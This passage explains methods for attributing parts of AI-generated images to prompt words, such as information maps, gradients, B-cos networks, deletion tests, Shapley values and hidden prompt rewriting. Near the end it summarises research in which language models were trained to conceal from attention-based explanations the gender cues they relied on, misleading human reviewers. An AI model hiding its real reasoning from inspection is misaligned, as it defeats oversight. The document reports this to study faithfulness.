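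Taken literally, the formula cannot give "bat" a positive unique part if BERT rates "bat" as the more probable word. The first minimum is then the surprise of "bat", and the second is at most that surprise minus the information in "bat". The redundancy is therefore at least 0.8, which is all the information in "bat", so the unique part could never be 0.6. The table applies the formula to the invented example, assuming that the two words' surprise values are at least 0.4 apart.

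| Part | Redundancy set to 0.6 | Formula, "bat" more probable | Formula, "baseball" more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Unique to "baseball" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Unique to "bat" | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Synergy | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The picture and the denoiser's predictions are the same in all three columns. Single pixels make the problem worse because they carry little information. The colour scale that Kong and colleagues used stops at 0.15 bits per pixel. If no pixel exceeds that, the redundancy map becomes a copy of the more probable word's ordinary information map once that word is about 11% more probable than the other. Unless the software rescales these quantities first, the map would not show what the two words share. Zawar and colleagues also use redundancy between gender words and occupations as a sign of bias, so those scores depend on the same choice.

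There is no agreed definition of redundancy to use instead. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no measure of redundancy can give a decomposition all three of these natural properties: parts that are never negative, a chain rule for building up the target's information piece by piece, and values that stay the same when the data are relabeled. Longer prompts are also a problem, because DiffusionPID compares two phrases at a time, and *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) shows that with more variables the synergies can add up to more than the total information in the system.

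Zawar and colleagues' examples are still suggestive. They made 242 prompts containing words with several meanings. In "he swung a baseball bat", "bat" had higher synergy with "baseball" than with "he" or "swung". When "mole" should have meant a spy among coworkers, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the animal, and the synergy between "mole" and "coworker" was low. When the model fused an elephant and a cat into one creature, the redundancy between the two words was high in the fused area. A version of the method that accounts for the rest of the prompt gave slightly tighter maps.

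These are selected pictures, with no count of how often low synergy or high redundancy correctly identified a failure. The method of comparison with other techniques also favoured DiffusionPID. For DAAM and the plain information maps, Zawar and colleagues kept only pixels that were more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average in both words' maps, which was bound to make the overlap look sparse.

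### Tracing the prediction back with gradients

The gradient ∂F/∂eᵢ measures how fast a score F of the image changes with eᵢ, the vector for word i. The method is simple, but *GrAInS* (2025), which studies language and vision-language models, notes that plain gradients can be unstable and can saturate, meaning that the output has stopped responding to the word. For example, if the strength t of "red" rises from 0 to 1 and the redness score is 2t, capped at 1, the gradient at full strength is zero even though the word raised the score from 0 to 1.

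Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline e′ to the actual vectors e:

IGᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(e′ + t(e − e′))/∂eᵢ dt

In the example, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1, which equals the actual rise in the score. The words' attributions always add up to F(e) − F(e′), a property called completeness. *GrAInS* found integrated gradients to be the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared.

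The result depends on the baseline. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (2023) uses padding tokens as the baseline and 100 points along the path. Padding would be a risky baseline for an early version of Stable Diffusion, where it can hold most of the prompt's meaning, unless it came from an empty prompt. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the prompt instead. At each denoising step, it keeps the partly generated text fixed and integrates from the masked prompt's internal values to the real prompt's. The same method could be applied to images by keeping the noisy latent fixed, which would separate the prompt's effect on one step from what happened in earlier steps.

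The main obstacle to detailed maps is the amount of computation they require. A single backward pass gives the gradient of one number with respect to every input, but the latent for a 512 by 512 pixel image has 16,384 values. Computing a separate gradient for each value at each of 50 steps would take 819,200 backward passes, or about 82 million with 100 path points per gradient. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces failures in language models, processes targets in batches, so that n targets need n/B passes for a batch size of B, though each pass does more work.

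A prompt has far fewer words than a picture has pixels, so working from words to pixels takes much less computation than working from pixels to words. Removing one word and rerunning the denoiser shows the change in all 16,384 values at once, and the information measure relies on this. Forward-mode differentiation, which follows a small change in one input through to every output, has the same advantage for gradients.

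The other way to save computation is to reduce the picture to a single score. Yadeta's (2025) master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models*, applies integrated gradients to the token vectors of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt as the score. This explains what raised the score, so anything in the picture that doesn't affect it gets no credit.

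To make a heat map, Yadeta's method multiplies a word's attention map by the size of a gradient at each location. In the thesis's pseudocode, that gradient is with respect to the latent and is the same for every word, so any difference between two words' maps comes from cross-attention, with the weaknesses already described. Yadeta reports a 12.4% better insertion score and a 9.1% better deletion score than two earlier methods, DF-CAM and DF-RISE. These scores measure how an output changes as one adds or removes inputs in order of their credit. According to *GRAF-VLA* (2026), DF-CAM adapts Grad-CAM to each denoising step, and DF-RISE uses perturbations instead of gradients. Grad-CAM weights a network's feature maps by their gradients.

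### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with one output number and passes credit back through the layers. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its credit. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) calls a conservation law. *LIG* (2026) shows that completeness plays the same role for integrated gradients within a layer. Neither property guarantees a faithful result, since dividing the total equally among all tokens would also conserve it.

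Relevance propagation needs special rules for attention layers because the attention weights and the values both depend on the input. Recent implementations for transformers compute the relevance scores by multiplying each input by a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which studies forecasting models, does this in a single backward pass, compared with 100 for integrated gradients with 100 path points. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes relevance propagation as more faithful than reading off attention weights, but treats it as computationally demanding because reading off the weights needs no backward pass.

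These implementations explain models that produce text or forecasts. Adapting them to an image generator would require choosing whether to explain one denoising step or propagate credit through the entire run. Each type of layer in a U-Net also needs a rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) may make that easier because its method, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that the software already keeps for calculating gradients and does not require rules for each architecture. A map of every pixel would still need a separate starting point for each output, as it does with gradients.

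### Building the explanation into the model

Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, changed the generator instead of analysing a finished one. For a given input x, one can write many neural networks as W(x)x + b(x). The first term divides neatly among the inputs, but the bias b(x) belongs to none of them. B-cos networks remove the bias and replace each ordinary neuron with

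f(x; w) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) ŵᵀx

Here w is the neuron's weight vector, ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely the directions of the input x and w match. B is a setting greater than 1. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, a perfect match gives an output of 1, while a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.25 instead of the usual 0.5. This pushes training towards weights that resemble the inputs they respond to.

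For a fixed input, the cosine factor is a constant, so the neuron multiplies its input by fixed weights. A stack of such layers reduces to one matrix, W(x). Cross-attention can be included in this matrix because its output is a weighted sum of text values. Unlike a plain attention map, the matrix includes the value vectors and the effects of later layers.

The scheme required several other changes to Stable Diffusion 2.1. The model predicts the clean image instead of the noise, and a deterministic sampler avoids adding new noise between steps. Each colour has a second channel for its complement, so that dark and bright pixels both produce clear signals. Bernold and colleagues also skipped most of the text encoder, so the denoiser receives CLIP's initial vector for each token, before any mixing between words. It ignores the start, end and padding tokens. The label "green" on a map therefore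 refers to that token alone. The drawback is that the encoder no longer helps resolve words whose meaning depends on context.

The relevance of token i is its share of the total contribution:

Sᵢ = |Σ W(x)ᵢ xᵢ| / Σⱼ |Σ W(x)ⱼ xⱼ|

The inner sums run over all pixels and colour channels. Because the formula sums before taking the absolute value, contributions can cancel. A token that adds 0.2 to a pixel's red channel and subtracts 0.2 from the complementary channel gets no credit for that change. However, summing first means the calculation requires little computation, since one backward pass gives the scores of all tokens.

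The matrix can be checked against the picture, which is rare among attribution methods. If W(x) captured the whole calculation, multiplying it by the prompt's vectors would reproduce the image. For "a penguin with green hat", the direct reconstruction was too dark. After Bernold and colleagues rescaled it using the complementary channels, the mean squared error was 0.0045, a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range. The match is close, but it comes from one picture made in four steps.

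Across the training prompts, "flamingo" had an average relevance of 27.8% and "cat" 15.6%, compared with 3.0% for "a" and 1.3% for "stock", which usually referred to the type of photograph. When one prompt asked for a shark and none appeared in the picture, the relevance of "shark" was 0.18%. A threshold on relevance would have flagged the omission without a separate image detector.

One example is not enough to support Bernold and colleagues' conclusion that the method reliably finds such failures. Every training caption contained a banana, cat, goat, flamingo or penguin, so the model had probably seen few sharks. An object the model knows well but leaves out would be a harder test. High relevance also doesn't prove that the model drew the right thing. One picture contained a purple, cloud-like shape, which Bernold and colleagues suspect appeared because the model associated "flamingo" with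 that colour.

The matrix also applies only to the prompt that produced it. Deleting a word changes the attention weights and the cosine factors, which changes the contribution of every remaining word. Removing a word with a relevance of 20% therefore wouldn't necessarily remove a fifth of the picture.

This transparency came with serious limitations. The model was trained on 100,000 pictures of five kinds of object and generates images of only 64 by 64 pixels. Its images were of lower quality than those of a standard model with the same training. Some biases also remain. The noisy image and the step number influence the result too, but the matrix assigns credit only to the prompt.

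A variant that predicted noise and used the full text encoder produced better pictures and worse explanations. In its reconstruction of a penguin, the orange beak and feet came out bright blue. The end token contributed far more than any word, and the 70 padding tokens together accounted for about 45% of the calculation. Bernold and colleagues advise caution with this variant's explanations. Most current generators depend on noise prediction and a full text encoder, which the researchers had to give up to get a readable explanation.

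### Comparing the costs

The table estimates the extra computation for a six-word prompt and a picture made in 50 steps. Each information method uses the same number of noise levels as in its original experiments. The gradient and relevance methods explain a single score, such as the average redness of the canopy, at every step.

| Method | Calculation | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stores existing attention weights | No extra passes |
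| Conditional information, six words | 100 noise levels × 7 prompts | 700 forward passes |
| DiffusionPID, one pair of words | 50 noise levels × 4 prompts | 200 forward passes |
| Integrated gradients, one score | 50 steps × 100 path points | 5,000 forward and backward passes |
| Relevance propagation, one score | 50 steps × 1 pass | 50 backward passes |
| B-cos relevance, all words | One pass through the whole run | 1 long backward pass, plus training a new model |

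Calculating conditional information takes about seven times as much computation as generating the picture, which takes 100 forward passes with guidance. That is too slow for every image on a busy service but practical for a sample or a disputed picture. The noise levels don't depend on one another, so a computer can process them in parallel. The measure needs only noise predictions on one image. Bernold and colleagues describe the method as needing several generations, but those were part of the test with deleted words.

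Kong and colleagues suggest that their approach could work with models available only through an online service, because it doesn't depend on the network's design. The service would still have to accept a noisy latent and return the predicted noise, but commercial image generators return finished pictures. Zawar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to closed models for this reason.

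## Changing the prompt and generating again

An auditor can change the prompt even when a closed service returns only finished pictures. To see what "red" does in "a red umbrella on a beach", the auditor generates the picture, deletes the word, generates again from the same seed and compares the results. The change builds up over every denoising step, unlike in a comparison of noise predictions on one noisy image. The result depends on what replaces the word, how many seeds the auditor tries and how they measure the difference.

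### Deleting or replacing a word

Deleting a word changes the prompt's token positions as well as its meaning. When "a red umbrella" becomes "an umbrella", the later tokens move up one position, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 fills the gap at the end with another padding token. Deleting a noun can also leave a broken phrase such as "a red on a beach", and the odd wording may cause some of the change in the picture.

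Replacing a word keeps the sentence intact, but shows the word's effect only relative to its substitute. If "red" is replaced with "blue" and the sky changes, either colour could be the cause. Even "person" is not a fully neutral substitute for "doctor", because the model has a default way of depicting a person. Trying several substitutes would show how much the result depends on the choice.

*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) edits concepts instead of tokens. A language model lists the concepts in a prompt, including implied ones such as the time of day, and proposes adding, removing or replacing one. It then adjusts the rest of the sentence to match. For example, if "woman" replaces "man" in a prompt about a man and his son, "his" becomes "her". The method therefore measures the effect of the concept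 as a whole, which is usually what an audit examines.

An automatic rater marks each picture yes or no, and a language model summarises the results as a list of edits that tend to work or fail. When the goal was to make pictures match their prompts less well, removing words for relations and actions worked on OpenAI's GPT-Image, and adding a conflicting setting worked on Google's Imagen 4. These are generalisations over many prompts and do not explain any single picture.

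### One seed or many

Tang and colleagues rejected this kind of test because small prompt edits changed their images so much. But such edits usually change an image less than a new seed does. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) measured the mean squared distance between the latents of two images. The median was about 1 after changing the seed and about 0.25 after changing one style modifier at the same seed, which is still a lot for one style word.

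With a single seed, an auditor cannot tell whether a boat vanished because of the deleted word or because almost any edit would have removed it. Averaging over many seeds gives the word's typical effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) defines a word's importance in these terms, as the divergence between the distributions of images with and without the word:

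Iᵢ = D( p(x | c without wᵢ) ‖ p(x | c) )

Here x is an image, c is the prompt, wᵢ is the word and D measures how far apart the two distributions are.

Reliable averages require many pictures. Suppose a beach appears in 85 of 100 pictures generated with a word in the prompt and in 70 of 100 generated without it. The difference is 0.15, but its standard error is about 0.06, so the true effect could plausibly be between 0.04 and 0.26. Four times as many pictures would halve that range. Using the same seeds for both prompts usually narrows it further, because the paired pictures are similar.

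However, averages describe the prompt, while a complaint usually concerns one picture. If deleting "red" removes a boat for only 3% of seeds, the average hardly changes, even if the disputed picture is one of those cases. An averaged difference map is also blurred, because the umbrella's position varies between pictures.

If the auditor copies the attention tables from the first run into the second, as Hertz and colleagues did, the two pictures line up and a pixel comparison shows where colours and textures changed. But copying requires access to the model's internals, and it stops the word from changing the layout, which may be the word's main effect. The change can also still spread beyond one object, as Tang and colleagues' rusty shovel example showed, and an accurate method should report that spread rather than correct for it.

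### Measuring the difference

Pixel distance is the simplest measure and the most likely to mislead. Moving an umbrella slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels, although a viewer would call it the same picture. Embedding distance compares vectors that a vision network computes from the two pictures. It is less sensitive to small shifts, but a single number cannot show whether the umbrella changed colour or the beach disappeared.

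Comparing which objects appear gives results that are easier to interpret. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) generates many images per prompt, runs an object detector on them and estimates how often each object appears. An auditor can do the same for prompts that differ in one word. The method misses anything the detector was not built to find, and it is only as accurate as the detector.

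Detector errors can even reverse a finding. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested how number words affect five open models. They used three detectors to count objects and also had people count the objects in 3,088 images. In pictures from FLUX.2 [klein], the Grounding DINO detector found fewer objects when the prompt said "twenty-five" than when it said "twelve", while people found more.

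### Comparing with edits that should not matter

Yue and Vance also checked whether changing the number in a prompt changed the count more than edits that left the number the same. Their prompts had the form "a photo of twelve" followed by the name of an object. They asked for a different number, wrote the same number in digits, or replaced "photo" with "photograph", all with the same starting noise. They also tried a new seed, and tried keeping the coarse part of the noise while redrawing only the fine detail.

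The table gives results for 64 types of object in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The change in count is the average absolute change in log(1 + n), where n is the number of objects, so 0.51 is a change by a factor of about 1.7. The layout column gives the correlation between small greyscale versions of the two pictures, for requests of more than ten objects.

| Change | Layout kept | Change in count, small numbers (2, 4, 8) | Change in count, large numbers (12, 20, 30) |
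|---|---|---|---|
| A different number | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Same number in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photograph" for "photo" | – | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| New fine detail in the noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| New seed | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

For small numbers, changing the number affected the count about two and a half times as much as respelling it did, but for large numbers the two changes had nearly the same effect. An auditor who compared only "twelve" with "thirty" would see the count change and might conclude that the number word controls it, although writing "12" would have changed it almost as much. Counting errors don't explain this, because two human counts of the same picture differed by only 0.12.

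The direction of the change supports the same reading. Among pairs whose counts differed, the larger request produced more objects in 91% of pairs for small numbers but 41% for large numbers, where chance would give 50%. Other models did better with requests between twelve and twenty-five. When people counted the objects, the larger request produced more in 73% of such pairs for FLUX.2 [klein] and 78% for Qwen-Image.

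A deletion test should therefore include a few harmless edits, such as a synonym or a different spelling, and credit a word only with the change beyond what those edits cause. The layout figures also partly answer Tang and colleagues' objection, since editing a number in the prompt left most of the composition intact in this newer model.

### Attention heads before and after a deletion

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, record Stable Diffusion's cross-attention during the deletion test, in which they remove one word and generate again with the same seed. Each attention head's "spike score" is the divergence between the distributions of its contributions over the tokens before and after the deletion. They report that heads specialise and that their roles vary over the denoising steps.

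The score shows which parts of the network react to a missing word, which comparing finished pictures cannot show. But some of the shift may occur only because a head's contributions must add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.2 for "red", 0.5 for "umbrella" and 0.3 for "beach". Without "red", the other two rise to 0.625 and 0.375 even if the head weights them in the same ratio as before. A fair comparison would first rescale the original contributions of the remaining words to add up to 1.

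The pictures also diverge after the first denoising step, so a head that behaves differently at step 30 may be responding to the changed picture rather than directly to the missing word. A head with a high score therefore reacted to the deletion but may not have caused the change in the image.

### SMILE: fitting a simple model to many edits

Deleting one word at a time uses only a few of the possible edits. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis, removes words in many combinations and fits a linear model to the results. The method, an extension of an earlier one called SMILE, works as follows:

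1. Make many versions of the prompt, each with a different selection of its words. Set zᵢ to 1 if word i is present and to 0 if it is missing.
2. Generate a picture from each version and measure its distance Δ from the original picture. The distance compares features from DINOv2, a vision network.
3. Give each version a weight w = exp(−(δ/σ)²), where δ is the distance between its text and the original prompt and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Versions close to the original count most.
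4. Choose the coefficients θ that minimise the weighted squared error of Δ ≈ θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ.

The coefficient θᵢ is the score of word i. It reflects how much the image as a whole changes when the word is missing, but not what changes or where.

Dehghani tested the method on three image editors, which alter an existing photograph according to an instruction. Much of the scene stays as it was in the photograph, so the results may not carry over to models that start from noise. The table reports fidelity, stability and keyword ranking. Fidelity, measured for the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", is the weighted R², the share of the variation in Δ that the linear model reproduces. Stability is the overlap between the word scores before and after adding "###" to a prompt. Keyword ranking measures how well the scores rank the words Dehghani had marked as important above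 the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Editor | Fidelity | Stability | Keyword ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Img2Img-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Diffusers-Inpaint | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The explanations were equally stable for all three editors, even though the linear model captured almost nothing of how Diffusers-Inpaint behaved, so a stable explanation can still be wrong. The keyword ranking measures plausibility because it compares the scores with a person's expectations.

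More edits did not improve the fit, and for Instruct-Pix2Pix, fidelity fell from 0.78 with 32 versions of the instruction to 0.51 with 256. A small sample makes the fit look better than it is, because eight adjustable numbers can match 32 data points quite closely. The instruction has only seven words, which allow 128 selections, so the run with 256 must have included repeats. Fidelity also depended on the choice of distance measures, ranging from 0.76 to 0.95 in a separate test with 30 versions. Explaining one instruction with 60 versions took about 20 minutes on Instruct-Pix2Pix, mostly to generate pictures.

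### Shapley values

A linear model assumes that each word adds a fixed amount, whatever the other words are. Words often overlap instead. In an invented example, an auditor measures how often a beach appears in pictures from prompts that never mention one:

| Words in the prompt | Share of images showing a beach |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.05 |
| "surfer" | 0.70 |
| "sunset" | 0.35 |
| "surfer" and "sunset" | 0.85 |

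Deleting "surfer" from the full prompt lowers the share by 0.50, and deleting "sunset" lowers it by 0.15. These effects add up to 0.65, but the two words together raise the share by 0.80. Single deletions miss the remaining 0.15 because each word partly makes up for the other when the other is deleted.

The Shapley value, which Baniecki and colleagues applied to concept maps, avoids this gap. It adds the words in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

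| Order | Contribution of "surfer" | Contribution of "sunset" |
|---|---|---|
| "surfer" first | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| "sunset" first | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.225 |

The averages add up to exactly 0.80. For a prompt with n words, the credit of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every selection S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the share of images showing a beach when the prompt contains only those words. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the prompt's words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

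Complete credits are not always the most useful. Someone who wants to know what removing "surfer" from the full prompt will do needs the 0.50 from the single deletion. The 0.575 is a fair share of the total, but no actual edit produces it.

Credits can also be negative. In Jeong and Lee's prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", the castle usually keeps the coaster from appearing. Deleting "coaster" would then change little, so the word would seem to have no effect, even if it would produce a coaster on its own. If the score is the share of images showing a coaster, "Neuschwanstein Castle" could have a negative Shapley value, because adding it makes a coaster less likely.

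Some published "Shapley values" are computed from single deletions. *VerifyPrompt* (2024) uses the term for prompt tokens but estimates each token's value by removing only that token and measuring the change in CLIPScore. In the beach example, this shortcut would give "surfer" 0.50 instead of 0.575.

The cost of true Shapley values doubles with every added word, since n words allow 2ⁿ selections:

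| Words | Prompts for single deletions | Prompts for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

With 100 seeds per prompt, a ten-word prompt requires 1,100 pictures for single deletions and 102,400 for exact Shapley values. At the 14.7 seconds per FLUX picture that Cui and colleagues measured, that is about four and a half hours for the deletions and 17 days for the Shapley values. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which divides credit among contributors of training data rather than among prompt words, also notes that querying models such as FLUX takes a lot of computation.

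Sampling orders at random reduces the work but introduces some sampling error. Fifty orders of ten words need at most 452 prompts. Treating phrases as units reduces the work further, since a prompt with four phrases has only 16 selections. It also avoids many of the ungrammatical fragments that come from selecting single words.

### Hidden prompt rewriting

Most of these methods need only prompts and finished pictures, so they can work on closed systems. The exceptions are copying attention tables and computing Maliha and Hougen's head scores, which require access to the model's internals. But many commercial services use a language model to rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it, so deleting one word from the original may change the rewritten prompt in many other ways.

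Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how its Azure cloud service rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3 until the model's retirement in March 2026. The service rewrote the prompt in every request, and customers could not switch this off. In Microsoft's example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The same prompt could produce a different rewrite each time.

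Newer systems still rewrite prompts. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, the language model that calls the image tool "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". The guide's example prompt is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which could mean that either animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". An auditor who saw only the picture might credit the image model with resolving the ambiguity, but the language model had already done so. According to a later version of the guide, developers can call GPT Image 2.5 either directly or through a language model, so an audit should record which route they used.

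Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes prompt rewriting as on by default for Imagen 3 and 4, though customers can turn it off. The service returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so with a longer prompt an auditor cannot see what the image model received. According to *imagen api*, an unofficial copy of Google's reference documentation, the seed setting does not work while rewriting is on. A comparison meant to hold the seed fixed would then vary both the text and the noise.

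Prompt rewriting can misdirect credit in two ways. First, it can add content that the auditor then attributes to the image model's reading of a word. In a hypothetical example, 90% of pictures for "a living room in Finland" show snow, compared with 5% for "a living room". With rewriting off, the first figure drops to 20% and the second stays at 5%. The word "Finland" therefore raises the share by 85 percentage points in the service as a whole but by only 15 in the image model, and rewriting accounts for the other 70. Second, the rewriter might put back what the auditor deleted. If the auditor deletes "beach" from a prompt and the rewriter adds a beach to the remaining "a red umbrella", the deletion will seem to have no effect.

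Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, found that such additions are common. They sent 8,960 prompts in 15 languages to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5 and collected the rewritten versions. For Finland, the rewriters added words such as "snow" and "birch" even to prompts about politics or advertising. In the Swiss and Nordic versions, at least one of the ten most distinctive added words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts.

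To separate the rewriter's effect from the image model's, Urman and colleagues gave GPT-Image's original and rewritten prompts to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 [dev], neither of which has a built-in rewriter. They kept all other settings the same and had a vision-language model describe the pictures. "Kangaroo" and "outback" were distinctive of the Australian pictures only when the prompts had been rewritten. India was a partial exception because the image models produced markers such as "bindi" from the original prompts too. This is good evidence that rewriting itself can add stereotypes, although the main experiment covered one rewriter and four English-speaking countries.

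The same design works for a single word. In its *prompt enhancement* documentation, Venice, another image service, advises users who want repeatable results to save the rewritten prompt and reuse it with rewriting off and a fixed seed. An auditor can measure a word's effect on the image model by deleting it from this saved prompt. To measure the word's effect on the whole service, the auditor deletes it from the user's prompt and averages over many rewrites and seeds.

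Both tests require the provider to reveal the rewritten text and accept it back unchanged. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator, but xAI withdrew access to its revised prompts. Without that access, an outside auditor can measure only the combined effect of the rewriter and the image model.

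## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

To test whether an attribution is faithful, researchers have to change something in the generator's computation, such as a word, an internal value or the learned weights, and see whether the result fits the attribution. Comparing a heat map with an object's outline doesn't test faithfulness, because it changes nothing in that computation. CLIPSeg outlined objects better than DAAM without any access to the generator, so a high overlap score is not evidence about how the generator works.

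Some overlap scores are poor evidence even that an attribution outlines an object accurately. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored highest on most models when the reference was a box drawn around the object. A comparison with exact object masks showed that these scores were high mostly because the box test was too easy.

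Human ratings have a similar weakness, because people can judge whether highlighting fits a word just by looking at the picture. Experiments on text classifiers have also shown that people will trust a misleading attention map. Those experiments were part of a dispute among language researchers over whether attention explains a model's output.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that read a text in both directions, give each word's vector an attention weight and predict from the weighted sum. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

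They compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.30 means that the two measures agree on the order of 65% of pairs. The ranges below cover the two possible answers in each task.

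| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Online posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that encoded each word separately. Agreement was much higher for this model, which suggests that the main problem was the mixing of information between words before attention.

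Jain and Wallace kept each trained model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. They often found very different weights that met this limit. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Patients whom the model identified as diabetic were an exception. Their predictions depended on a few telling words, and changing the weights did change the prediction.

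Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are also imperfect standards. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Still, in most of Jain and Wallace's tasks, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention.

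Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one of several possible explanations, so an alternative does not make the original false.

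They proposed checking first whether a model needs attention at all. On two news tasks, giving every word the same weight barely lowered performance, so they excluded those tasks from the debate. They then trained whole models to make nearly the same predictions as the originals while using very different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as they had in the text-by-text search.

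However, the alternative weights were usually less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave different sets of fixed weights to a simple model that processed each word separately. The table shows the model's F1 score with each set, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Task | Equal weights | Original attention | Alternative attention |
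|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the weights explain a particular prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

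*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) met the objection about trained models, because its models actually used the misleading weights. One task was to identify a person's gender from a biography. BERT scored 100% with an average of 80.8% of its attention on gendered words. A version trained to hide its use of these words scored 99.9% with less than 0.001% of its attention on them. Accuracy was only 72.8% when the words were removed, so the altered model must still have been using them.

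Some altered models moved the pronouns' information into neighbouring words' vectors before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues blocked all attention to the pronouns in one such model, it still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly. Models that could not do this made the pronouns' vectors larger, so a tiny attention weight still had a large effect.

They also showed three graduate students attention maps from models that distinguished physicians from surgeons, partly by gender. With the original maps, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the altered maps, they thought it had influenced 0%, although the model still used gender and was about as accurate. The students' average trust in the maps fell only from 3.00 to 2.67 on a four-point scale. Three raters is a small group, but the result is a strong reason not to use human approval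 as a test of faithfulness.

### What carries over to image generators

In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the prompt reaches the image only through cross-attention. The model therefore needs attention as a whole, but the weight at one position doesn't necessarily measure the effect of the word at that position. Words in Jain and Wallace's text classifiers could also reach the prediction only through the attention-weighted sum, so having only one route doesn't make attention a better explanation in Stable Diffusion than in those classifiers.

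Mixing between words is as much of a problem in image generators. With CLIP, swapping the end tokens between prompts can change which object appears in the image, and some text encoders trained together with their denoisers store meaning in the padding tokens. These models moved information away from the words without anyone training them to deceive. A cross-attention map also leaves out the size of the value vectors, which matters here as it did for Pruthi and colleagues.

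The argument from alternative attention weights is probably weaker for images. A classifier's output can be a single number, which many different sets of weights could produce. An image's latent has thousands of values, so it should be harder to find very different weights that give the same picture. Machine translation is a closer comparison, because its output also has many parts. When Pruthi and colleagues cut attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0%, translation quality hardly changed (BLEU fell from 24.4 to 23.7). When they cut it to 1.1%, BLEU fell to 20.6, still above the 18.5 for equal weights.

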